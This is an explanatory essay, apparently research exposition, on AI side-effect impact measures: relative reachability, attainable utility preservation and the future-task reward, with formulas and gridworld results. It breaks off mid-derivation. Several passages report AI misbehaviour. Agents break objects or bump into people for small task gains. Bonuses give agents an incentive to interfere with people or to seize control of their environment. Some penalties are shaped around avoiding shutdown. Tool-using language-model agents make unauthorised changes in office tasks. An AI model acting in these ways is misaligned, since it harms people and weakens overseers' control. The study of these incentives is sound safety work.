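# Do AI impact measures share a foundation in preserving future options?

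## Side effects and the idea of preserving options

An impact measure quantifies how much an AI agent's behaviour has changed what matters in its environment. Designers add it to the agent's task reward, as a penalty or a bonus, so that the agent does its task without changing more of the world than the task requires. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, list three main ways of measuring impact. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states of its environment harder to reach. Attainable utility preservation penalises it for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its task. The future-task reward rewards it for staying able to do later tasks that nobody has specified yet. The three measures use different formulas, but their designers describe them in similar words, as ways of keeping future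 options open. It is less obvious whether the similarity goes beyond the wording.

### The side effects problem

Discussions of side effects usually start with an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the quickest route, and the reward includes no penalty for knocking it over, so the robot will probably do so. This is a side effect, a change to the environment that the task did not require and that the designer may regret. Side effects can occur without any malfunction, because a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest. An agent that maximises such a reward will sacrifice any amount of the rest for "even a tiny advantage" on the task.

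Household machines already cause side effects. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

Some tasks require damage, though. Victoria Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, notes that a robot carrying boxes can easily walk around a vase, whereas a robot cooking an omelette has to break some eggs, so the broken eggs are not a side effect. Both breakages are irreversible, so the simple safety rule "never do anything you cannot undo" would forbid the omelette no matter how large the reward for making it, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Replacing the rule with a bonus for reversibility doesn't help much either. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues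 (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, observe that the agent loses the whole bonus when it breaks the first egg, so the bonus gives it no reason to avoid further irreversible damage, such as setting the kitchen on fire.

A penalty for breaking vases can protect a vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or gouge the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify and penalise every such disruption. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call the listing approach "both labor-intensive and brittle". In practice, designers patch the reward each time they see the agent misbehave, which does not address effects that nobody foresaw or noticed. Krakovna and colleagues liken this to the frame problem of classical AI, the difficulty of specifying everything that an action does *not* change. They also expect the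 problem to get worse, because more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps in a list.

Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by dividing a reward into two parts. The first describes the task, and designers specify it reasonably well because they built the agent for that task and have thought about it. The second describes how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. It has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and most mistakes occur there.

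There are two reasons to hope for a general remedy anyway. First, very different jobs have similar side effects, so a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over the furniture. Second, people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good. Amodei and colleagues claim the second reason holds only on average, and they note that a robot need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes.

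### Markov decision processes

The three measures share a mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not also depend on earlier history. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Its reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and it has to be rescued.

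A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low". An environment is *deterministic* if the same action in the same state always has the same result, and *stochastic* if chance plays a part. The can robot's environment is stochastic because a search that starts with a high battery sometimes leaves the battery high and sometimes drains it to low.

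The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent must wait for it. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A *value function* gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. The best attainable value, V_r(s), is the value of state s under the best policy for reward r.

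Suppose an agent can reach the far side of the room in two steps by going through the vase, or in four by going around it. If arriving earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the route through the vase is worth 0.81 and the detour about 0.66. An agent that maximises value therefore breaks the vase to gain about 0.15.

### The penalty recipe

Most proposals change that calculation in the same way. At every step, in the version that Krakovna and colleagues give, the agent receives

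r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s the current state and s′ a *baseline state* for comparison, for instance the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. The *deviation measure* d gives the distance of s from s′ in whatever sense its designer thinks important, and β sets the weight of the penalty against the task. The future-task reward is a bonus, but it fits the recipe too if one reads it, as Lindner and colleagues do, as a payment for similarity to the baseline.

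Suppose the penalties for breaking something total 0.3 when discounted to the start. The route through the vase is then worth 0.51, less than the detour, so the robot walks around. Now suppose another robot has to make an omelette, which is also two steps away and also worth 1 on completion. It can't do this without breaking eggs, and its only alternative is to do nothing, which is worth zero. Since 0.51 is more than zero, it breaks the eggs. The same penalty produces both behaviours, without anyone having to list which breakages are allowed.

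The value of β matters. In this toy case, the agent breaks the vase if the total penalty is below 0.15 and doesn't make the omelette if it is above 0.81. Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP that the default method is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent begins to act. She called this ad hoc and conceded that too large a step could skip the useful range. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which introduced attainable utility preservation, suggests interpreting the weight more loosely, as the designer's belief about how badly the task reward might be wrong.

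The recipe has three parts: the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight. A designer can change one and keep the others, and can often trace bad behaviour to one of them. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of experiments that combined these parts in different ways, attributes some failures to the choice of baseline. Another failure, pushing a box into a corner from which it can't be moved, came from the deviation measure, and no choice of baseline fixed it. So anyone who calls two impact measures "the same" needs to say which parts they mean, because two measures can define loss in the same way but compare the present with different baselines.

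### Keeping the right goal within reach

The naive choice for d, the amount of change between two states of the world, has two problems. First, the distance between states depends on how they are described. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can be described as either a constant environment or a constantly changing one. Second, distance is symmetric. Krakovna notes that an agent penalized for distance from the default outcome is penalized as much for saving a vase that was about to break as for breaking one that was safe, although the second is clearly worse.

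The alternative is to look at what the agent can still do afterwards. In one of the test worlds that Leike and colleagues built, an agent has to reach a goal square, but a box blocks the way. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A longer route pushes it to the right, and from there the agent can still push it back. The agent's visible reward covers only reaching the goal and the time taken. A hidden score, which the agent never sees, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. The two routes differ in which positions the box can still reach afterwards, which a count of moved objects would miss because the box moves either way.

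Turner and colleagues connect this point about boxes to what people want by treating reward design as a game over several rounds. Designers write a reward, the agent optimises it, the designers see what went wrong and correct the reward, and the agent optimises the new one. A correction helps only if the corrected goal is still achievable. For example, if a robotic factory assistant has wrecked an expensive machine, correcting the robot's reward will not restore the machine.

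Nobody knows in the early rounds which goal will turn out to be the right one, but damage tends to affect many goals at once. Spilt paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with the production of everything it could have made. An agent that stays able to achieve a wide range of goals therefore probably stays able to achieve the right one, "even without knowing anything about it". The three measures supposedly share this idea.

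The argument assumes that the ability to pursue one goal goes along with the ability to pursue others, including largely unrelated ones, and nothing guarantees this in general. Turner and colleagues have some evidence for it. In small gridworlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to produce careful behaviour, whereas they would have expected to need an enormous number if the abilities were unrelated. This is encouraging for gridworlds but weak evidence about kitchens or factories. Krakovna raises a different worry, that people may care about some effects that leave every option open, so an agent could preserve all its options and still do something its designer hates.

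Preserving options is still an attractive idea because guaranteeing that an agent learns the right goal may be very hard, while keeping that goal achievable may be much easier. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes this prospect as a "minimalistic form of value alignment".

### One idea or three?

The claim that impact measures are related goes back to the early papers. In 2019, Turner and colleagues wrote that their penalty "naturally captures and unifies several concepts in the literature", including avoiding side effects, minimising change to the environment and keeping states reachable. They described relative reachability as a special case of their method. Krakovna and colleagues, who designed relative reachability, accept a similar claim, but say it holds "under certain conditions".

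In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the two earlier methods had supplied an intuitive definition of side effects in terms of available options, together with "somewhat ad-hoc auxiliary rewards" that worked well in practice on gridworlds. They presented the future-task reward as more principled, "deriving an optionality-based auxiliary reward from simple assumptions". Krakovna was more direct on the AXRP podcast, where she called the three methods "different variations of the same idea" and said, "It's all about the agent preserving its future options."

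Others who know the methods well are less certain that they share a foundation. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) share the intuition that an agent should optimise its stated reward while staying able to pursue other goals. But they found "no consensus on the formal optimization problem" that such methods solve, two years after the 2020 paper had offered a theoretical grounding. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner and Multicore, gives two of the methods different purposes. The hope for relative reachability is that the agent stays able to reach the correct goal, while the hope for attainable utility preservation is that it "doesn't take control away from us".

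Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who built the measures. They know the details best, but they also have some reason to see their own method as the general one. Agreement is also easy while "option" has no fixed meaning. It can mean a state to reach, a reward to collect or a task to finish, and it can belong to the agent or to the people around it. So it helps to break the claim of a shared foundation into three questions.

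- **Do the measures have the same aim?** This is about what each is meant to protect, and for whom. An agent that can still reach many goals is one thing to want, and people who can still overrule the agent are another.
- **Are they the same formula?** Give the measures the same environment, the same baseline and matching weights, and see whether they score behaviour alike. Algebra can settle this without anyone agreeing on what the measures are for.
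- **Does one derivation justify them?** A formula can match intuition and pass every test in a gridworld while nobody can say why it should be that formula. A justification would start from assumptions about what the agent does not yet know, and when it will find out, and show that an agent doing its best under those assumptions would act as the measure tells it to.

The answers need not agree. Two impact measures can use the same formula for different purposes, and a different approach might serve one of those purposes better. The derivation is the most demanding of the three, because a proof that supports one formula can fail for another that differs only in its baseline.

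## Measures based on reachable states and on attainable utility

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both improve on a simpler measure, unreachability, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline.

### Reachability and unreachability

The *reachability* of a state g from a state s is a measure of how easily the agent could get from s to g if it tried. Krakovna and colleagues define it as

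R(s; g) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to arrive and E is the expected value, an average over chance. If g is three steps away and γ is 0.9, its reachability is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the agent is already at g, the reachability is 1. If it can never get there, N is infinite and the reachability is 0. This is an ordinary value function for an agent whose only reward is 1 on arriving at g.

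Nobody has to search through every policy to compute it, because reachability follows a recursion:

R(s; g) = γ · max over a of Σ p(z | s, a) · R(z; g), with R(g; g) = 1

Here p(z | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state z, and the sum runs over all states z. The agent takes the action with the highest average reachability of g from the next state, and γ discounts the result for that step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the only useful action leads to g half the time and to a state from which g can't be reached the other half. Then R is 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45.

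If γ is 1, delay does not reduce reachability. Any finite number of steps counts as 1 and an infinite number as 0, so reachability becomes the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach g, which is 0.5 in the example. Krakovna and colleagues call this *undiscounted* reachability and prove that the discounted version approaches it as γ approaches 1. The undiscounted version registers only changes that the agent may be unable to reverse, while the discounted version also registers reversible changes that take time to undo.

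*Unreachability*, defined as 1 − R(s; s′), measures how hard it is to get from the current state s back to the baseline state s′. It is a natural choice, and researchers in safe exploration (keeping a learning agent safe while it experiments) often require the agent to remain able to return to its starting state.

Unreachability can't exceed 1, and a single irreversible action is enough to bring it there. An agent therefore receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so once it has broken the first, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others.

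The same defect appears in the box world that Leike and colleagues built. Even on the careful route, the agent ends up on the other side of the box after pushing it back, so it never returns to the exact starting state. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues fix this by looking at every state rather than only the baseline. Relative reachability is

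d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; g) − R(s; g), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over all states g. For each g, the formula takes the reachability of g from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the current state. If the result is a loss, it counts. If it is a gain, it counts as zero. The penalty is the average loss.

In the box world, pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable. Pushing it to the right makes fewer states unreachable, so the penalty is smaller and the longer route can score higher.

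Krakovna and colleagues give a smaller example. A room with two vases has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. The agent can reach all four from the state with both intact. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach that state or the one with only the second broken. It has lost two of the four states, so with undiscounted reachability the penalty is 1/2. If it breaks both vases, it loses three states and the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

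This is an improvement, but the penalty falls mostly on the first few things the agent breaks. In a room with many independent vases, each break halves the number of states the agent can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − (1/2)^k. That is 1/2 for one vase, 3/4 for two, and very nearly 1 for a hundred. From the eleventh vase on, each break adds less than 1/2,000, so an agent that has already broken ten has little reason to stop. The omelette-making agent had a more extreme version of this problem, because it lost its whole reversibility bonus with the first egg.

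This happens because every state has the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because people care about some states much more than others. This could also solve the vase problem. If all the weight went to the hundred states in which exactly one vase survives, breaking each vase would add the same penalty of 1/100. But a person or a learning process would then have to pick out those states, and the method was attractive because it didn't require that.

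The exact formula is hard to compute in large environments because it needs the reachability of every state from every other, and a thousand states make a million pairs. Krakovna and colleagues propose using a set of representative states instead. They also define a softer version for such environments, in which the agent gets partial credit for reaching a state similar to g. Another limitation is that reachability accounts for the time it takes to get to a state but not for the rewards along the way, so a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step would incur a huge negative reward.

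### The attainable utility penalty

Turner and colleagues replace states with reward functions. The designer supplies a set of *auxiliary reward functions* in addition to the task reward, and the measure penalizes the agent for changing how well it could do on each of them. The set doesn't have to include the reward function the designer should have written.

The penalty uses *action values*. The action value Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from auxiliary reward function i if it takes action a in state s and then does as well as possible by that function. Writing ∅ for the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

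Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

with the sum running over the auxiliary reward functions. The vertical bars mean that a gain costs as much as a loss, partly so that the agent has no incentive to escape being switched off. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary reward function per state and only losses counted.

The size of this sum is arbitrary, because doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty without changing anything the agent can do. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by a scaling term, the total the agent could collect after doing nothing:

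Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

and the agent maximises

r(s, a) − β · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Suppose there are three auxiliary reward functions, and an agent that does nothing can still collect 10, 6 and 4 from them. Pushing a crate into a corner would change these figures to 10, 3 and 5. The penalty is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 and the scaling term is 20, so the ratio is 0.2. With β at 0.67, the agent's reward for the push falls by about 0.13.

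The scaling term also gives β a fairly concrete meaning. In most of the test environments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can earn nothing more from any auxiliary function. The penalty then equals the scaling term, and a goal worth 1 yields only 1 − β. An agent with β above 1 should therefore never finish, and in the experiments it never did, despite the different environments and random auxiliary rewards.

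The agent learns the action values while it learns the task, so its reward function keeps changing during training. Turner and colleagues prove that in a finite environment, under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates, the penalised reward and the agent's value estimates still converge with probability 1.

### Why preserve arbitrary goals?

Turner and colleagues justify this approach with the repeated game in which the designer corrects the reward function between rounds. They want the agent to have low *regret* over the whole game, where regret is the difference between the most reward the agent could have earned and the reward it did earn, under the correct reward function. Early mistakes that lose little reward are tolerable, but a mistake that makes the correct goal unattainable adds to the regret in every later round.

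Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), quantifies this with *proportional regret*, the share of the gap between the best and the worst attainable value that a policy gives up. If any reward function could be the correct one and the agent is never corrected, no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below one half, because a policy that does well under one reward function does equally badly under its negative.

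Corrections change the picture. Suppose that the designer steps in after t steps and can give the agent any policy at all. Suppose also that the agent is certain to be able to return to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that its proportional regret is then at most

1 − γ^(t+k)

whatever the correct reward function is. With γ at 0.996, a correction after 20 steps and a return trip of 5 steps limit the loss to about 10 per cent.

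This supports the general idea but not quite the attainable utility penalty, because the proof requires that the agent can return to its starting state, which is the condition measured by plain unreachability. In many environments, no agent can meet this condition. Turner gives an example where the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start, so no policy can rule out the maximum regret.

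The attainable utility penalty is meant for these messier cases, where it relies on a link between the agent's abilities to pursue different goals. The link is plausible, since an agent that is destroyed can't pursue any goal and one that becomes faster can probably pursue most goals better. But Turner said in a 2021 AXRP interview that at the time of the 2019 paper he had "no idea" how to explain the link formally, and that he began his later work on power to find out.

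The repeated game also has only one designer. Turner said in the same interview that he had become less excited about using such penalties on very capable systems. He expected that if many firms could each decide how much impact to allow, competition would push some of them to allow too much.

### Results in Box, Options and Damage

Krakovna and colleagues tested unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility in the box world, which they call Box. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step. It learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less over time and not at all in the last 1,000. A score of 1 meant it took the safe route, and a score of 0 meant it pushed the box into the corner.

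Unreachability scored 0 with all three baselines tested, no better than using no penalty. Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored close to 1 with every baseline.

For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that gave the best hidden score, so a badly chosen β can't explain why unreachability failed. The same procedure makes the other two measures look somewhat better than they would in practice. It shows that a good weight exists, but a designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score to help find it.

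Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. Options is the box world again, with a crate. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent can bump into them. In both, reaching the goal is worth 1 and a hidden score deducts 2 for the side effect, so an agent that reaches the goal but causes the side effect scores −1.

Turner and colleagues deliberately made the auxiliary rewards uninformative. In each trial they generated 30 reward functions, each of which gave every state a random number between 0 and 1, without singling out crates or people. The agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its current best policy for another 2,000. The researchers set γ to 0.996 and β to 0.67.

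An agent without a penalty went straight to the goal in both worlds, pushing the crate into the corner in Options and bumping into the person in Damage. The attainable utility agent reached the goal without doing either. Relative reachability also passed both tests, as did every variant of attainable utility that Turner and colleagues tried, so these two worlds give no reason to prefer one measure to the other. The variants' results differed only in the other three gridworlds, which test how an agent responds to shutdown and to changes already under way.

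β and γ still needed tuning when the rewards were random. When β was small, the agent again pushed the crate into the corner. When γ was low, it received a large penalty just for moving, because its action values depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. Raising γ above about 0.996 made the action values harder to learn, and performance in Options fell.

### Attainable utility distance

Why should random reward functions produce a sensible penalty at all? Turner gives part of an answer by treating them as a sample. Imagine a very large population of reward functions, each with values between 0 and 1. The *attainable utility distance* between two states is the average, over that population, of the absolute difference in best attainable value:

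d(s, s′) = E |V_r(s) − V_r(s′)|

where r is a reward function picked at random from the population. If an action can lead to several states, the best attainable value is averaged over them first.

A designer who uses 30 random reward functions is in effect sampling from this population. Ignoring the factors β and γ and the scaling term, the average penalty estimates the distance between where an action leads and where doing nothing leads. Anything proved about that distance therefore also applies roughly to the penalty.

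Turner proves that the attainable-utility measure is a true distance as long as the population is spread continuously. This means that it is zero only between identical states, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never makes it shorter. Relative reachability can differ by direction. It records a loss if a vase is intact in the baseline and the agent breaks it, but it records nothing if the vase is broken in the baseline and the agent has kept it intact.

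The distance between any two states is less than 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. If the agent can move from either state to the other in one step, with certainty, the distance between them is less than 1. A step that the agent can immediately undo therefore covers less than 0.4 per cent of the upper bound, as one would want from a measure of side effects. More generally, two states are close if, under any given policy, the agent would spend its time in much the same states whichever of the two it started from.

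The distance is also at least as large as the difference between the two states' average best attainable values. This average is the basis of POWER, Turner's measure of an agent's general ability to achieve goals, so an action that greatly raises or lowers that ability compared with doing nothing must have a large distance. Turner also proves that, for an agent that doesn't discount the future, losing more long-run options never brings it closer to the state that doing nothing would have led to.

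The sampling error is also bounded. If the distance is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 30 reward functions give an estimate within 0.25 of the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so a larger environment doesn't need a larger sample. But with five reward functions the guaranteed margin is about 0.6, which is nearly useless, so the bound can't explain why five were enough in the gridworlds.

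The two-vase room shows how the distance compares with the other measures. If an agent doesn't discount the future and each of the four states has a random reward between 0 and 1, its best plan is to go to the highest-reward state it can still reach and stay there. The expected maximum of m such rewards is m/(m + 1), so the state where the agent ends up has an expected reward of 4/5 if it starts with both vases intact, 2/3 if it starts with one broken and 1/2 if it starts with both broken.

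| Baseline state | Current state | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | First vase broken | 1 | 1/2 | 2/15 |
| Both intact | Both broken | 1 | 3/4 | 3/10 |
| Only second vase broken | Only first vase broken | 1 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

In the last row the agent's average prospects are 2/3 in either state, so a measure of its general ability would show no change. Relative reachability and attainable utility distance both show a change because they compare states or reward functions one at a time, so a gain on one can't cancel a loss on another. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about *empowerment*, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that destroyed one object and replaced it with another could keep the same empowerment.

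The table also shows that the second vase adds less to the penalty than the first under relative reachability (1/4 against 1/2), but more under attainable utility distance (1/6 against 2/15). With a hundred vases, the attainable utility penalty for breaking the first is almost zero. Breaking it halves the number of reachable states, but the best of 2^99 random rewards is practically as good as the best of 2^100. An auxiliary reward for each intact vase would solve this, but the designer would have to know in advance that vases matter.

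### Beyond small gridworlds

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) did stop using uniformly random rewards when they moved to a larger environment, SafeLife, although for a different reason. SafeLife is a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. Learning the action values of a uniformly random reward function there would have taken far too much training experience.

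"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" used only one auxiliary reward function. The agent first took random actions for 100,000 steps in the game SafeLife. A neural network then learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent's tasks were to create or remove certain cells. A hidden score measured how much the agent disturbed patterns of green cells, since the task reward ignored this damage.

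On the hardest task, in which new cells keep appearing at random, the attainable utility agent earned 111 per cent of the reward earned by the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and caused 39 per cent of the side effects. Results on the other tasks were mixed. On one, it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on another it caused 63 per cent as many and earned less reward. An agent with a crude penalty for every changed cell caused fewer side effects than the attainable utility agent on both of these tasks, where little changed unless the agent changed it. On the hardest task, however, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

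Turner and colleagues suspect that one reward function was enough because destroying patterns lowers the best attainable value for a wide range of rewards. The results fit that explanation but don't establish it, since the compressed reward also carried information about what the environment looked like. When they replaced that reward with a random projection of the agent's observations, the method still did well on the hardest task but reduced side effects only slightly on the others.

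A 2025 gridworld study shows that a penalty of this kind can stop an agent from doing damage even when damage is the right choice. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their penalty uses random reward functions and counts only losses. When an empty vat was in the way, an ordinary agent left about 4 per cent of vats intact, and the penalty raised this to over 99 per cent. When a person was trapped inside, the ordinary agent rescued them 99 per cent of the time, but only because the vat was on its route. The penalty cut the rescue rate to 0.3 per cent. Tong and colleagues had to add a separate reward, based on the trapped person's situation, to get the agent to smash the vat to save the person.

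Side effects are also common in current AI agents that use software tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The benchmark defines damage by what the user authorised, whereas the measures discussed here define it by what the agent can still do. An option-based penalty would therefore be very small for an unauthorised change that is easy to undo.

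*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the attainable utility penalty a smaller role, as one of five separate objectives. It ranks the penalty below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task itself. Because the agent may not know what state it is in, the penalty is averaged over its beliefs about the state. The objectives' weights are far enough apart that no amount of task reward can make up for a larger impact, so the agent no longer trades the two against each other as it does in the basic recipe.

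## The future-task reward

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both start with a formula that seems to capture impact. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead started by asking why side effects matter. Their answer is that people will want to do other things in the same environment later. Breaking a vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it. On AXRP, Krakovna said that breaking the vase wouldn't matter in a throwaway environment with no later tasks.

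### The bonus for later tasks

Krakovna and colleagues model this with two tasks. The agent does the current task first, without knowing what the second will be. Nobody resets the environment in between, so the second task starts in whatever state the first one left. A real household would produce a long series of tasks, but two are enough for the consequences of the first to matter.

The designer now has to say which later tasks are possible, which should be easier than saying what counts as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues keep these tasks very simple. Later task i has a single goal state, g_i, and pays 1 when the agent arrives there and nothing otherwise. Its best attainable value from state s is simply the reachability of g_i,

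V_i(s) = E[γ^N_i(s)]

where N_i(s) is the number of steps the best policy for that task takes.

The agent doesn't know which task is coming, so it averages over the possible tasks. F(i) is the probability of task i. Krakovna and colleagues treat every state as equally likely to be the goal, so F(i) = 1/|S|. If the later task started now, its expected value would be Σ F(i) V_i(s).

The agent also doesn't know when the later task will start. Here the derivation uses a second reading of the discount factor, as the probability that the current task continues for another step. With γ at 0.99, there is a 1 per cent chance at every step that the current task stops and the later one begins. If the agent has reached a terminal state, meaning one that ends the current task, the later task is certain to begin. So D(s), the probability that the later task starts in state s, is 1 if s is terminal and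 1 − γ if it isn't. The bonus is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) V_i(s)

and the agent receives it at every step, on top of the task reward.

The factor D(s) makes the weights on the bonus add up to 1, however long the task takes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the task ends after two steps. The agent collects the bonus with weight 0.1 at the start, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 after one step and 0.81 × 1 = 0.81 at the end, for a total of 1. The weights also add up to 1 if the task never ends. The total bonus is therefore β times a weighted average of the later task's value over the times it might begin, and an agent can't increase it just by taking longer. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that if γ is 1, nothing can interrupt the current task, and the agent gets the bonus only at the end.

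The weight β now represents the importance of later tasks relative to the current one. Krakovna and colleagues set it to the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. A designer can find this value from the task reward alone, whereas in the 2018 experiments on relative reachability, β was chosen using a hidden score.

A uniform F does not favor intact vases, and the vase is broken in many of its goal states. Breaking the vase lowers the bonus because the agent could previously reach goal states with the vase intact or broken, and now can reach only those where it is broken.

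The future tasks in the paper by Krakovna and colleagues each have one goal state and a reward of 1, and a NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen with more complex rewards. Krakovna and colleagues answer that complicated tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has avoided breaking two different vases can also do a task that needs both. This seems right for tasks that depend on what still exists. It is less convincing for tasks that give rewards along the way, such as keeping a room warm all day, which attainable utility can represent directly.

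The choice of F also remains open. Lindner and colleagues object that somebody still has to specify which tasks the agent might want to achieve later. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning F from human feedback, but that would bring back some of the work the method was supposed to save. The argument also began with what people may want later, whereas V_i measures what this agent could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the futures the method protects as "the agent's own options".

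### Reversibility as a special case

Suppose there is only one possible later task, which is to return to the starting state s_0. Then F is 1 for that task and 0 for every other, and the bonus becomes

β · D(s) · R(s; s_0)

This is the ordinary reward for reversibility. A designer who uses it is in effect assuming that the agent's only future task will be to put everything back.

Breaking the first egg makes it impossible to return to the start, which is why the omelette-making agent had nothing more to lose. With a uniform F, returning to the start is only one task among many. The agent loses that task's term when it breaks the first egg, but it keeps the terms for all the other goals it can still reach, including those that need an unburnt kitchen.

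One NeurIPS reviewer thought reversibility might still be better at catching damage that nobody foresaw, arguing that a robot walking through a museum would need a separate future task for each statue. This isn't a problem if F covers every state, since any goal state in which a statue is intact protects that statue, and a single goal can protect many statues. The objection is stronger when a designer replaces the full set of states with a short list of tasks, because the list may leave out the statues.

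Another reviewer worried about the opposite problem, that the agent would do too little. If eggs are scarce and the agent might later need them for a cake, it may never make breakfast. The rule for choosing β addresses this by rejecting any weight that stops the agent from completing its current task. But the rule is crude, because it reduces the importance of all later tasks together, including those that don't involve eggs.

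### Interference and the Sushi gridworld

The bonus as it stands has a serious fault because it can reward the agent for interfering with people. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich. Once the sandwich is gone, every later task that involves it is impossible, and the agent's bonus falls by as much as if the agent had destroyed it. The agent can prevent this loss by taking the sandwich away before the person eats it.

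Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, meaning that the agent departs from the default course of action for some purpose other than its task. Stealing a sandwich does little harm, but the same incentive could be dangerous in a more capable system. In a remark added to the AXRP episode, Krakovna warned that such an agent might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop people from eliminating options.

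In their work on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues had already built a gridworld to test for this. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent has the unrelated task of reaching a goal square. If it steps onto the square with the dish, it pushes the dish off the belt and the person goes hungry.

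In the original version, the agent could reach the goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish, so an agent with no penalty sometimes interfered by accident. In the 2020 version, the route that interferes with the dish is longer. This is a better test because an agent that takes it loses some task reward, and only the bonus can explain that choice.

The 2020 paper also turned the idea into a definition. Take away the task by setting its reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent receives only the bonus. Let π′ be the *baseline policy*, the default course of action, such as doing nothing. For any policy π, let

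W_π(s_0) = E[Σ γ^T · bonus(s_T)]

be the total discounted bonus the agent can expect from the start, where s_T is its state after T steps. There is an *interference incentive* if some policy π has

W_π(s_0) > W_π′(s_0)

If nobody has asked the agent to do anything, the default should be at least as good for it as anything else.

The plain bonus fails this test even in a small example with two states, 0 and 1. Action a takes the agent from state 0 to state 1, which it can't leave, and action b keeps it in state 0. The baseline policy always chooses a. State 0 could represent a world where the dish is still on the belt, and state 1 a world where the person has eaten it.

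The two possible later tasks are reaching state 0 and reaching state 1. From state 0, the first is worth 1 because the agent is already there, and the second is worth γ because it is one step away. From state 1, the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1.

Compare an agent that follows the baseline with one that always chooses b. Both start in state 0 and receive the same bonus there. From then on, the baseline agent is in state 1 and collects β(1 − γ)F(1) at every step. Discounted and added up, this comes to

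γβ · F(1)

The agent that stays in state 0 collects, over the same steps,

γβ · (F(0) + γF(1))

The second total is larger whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

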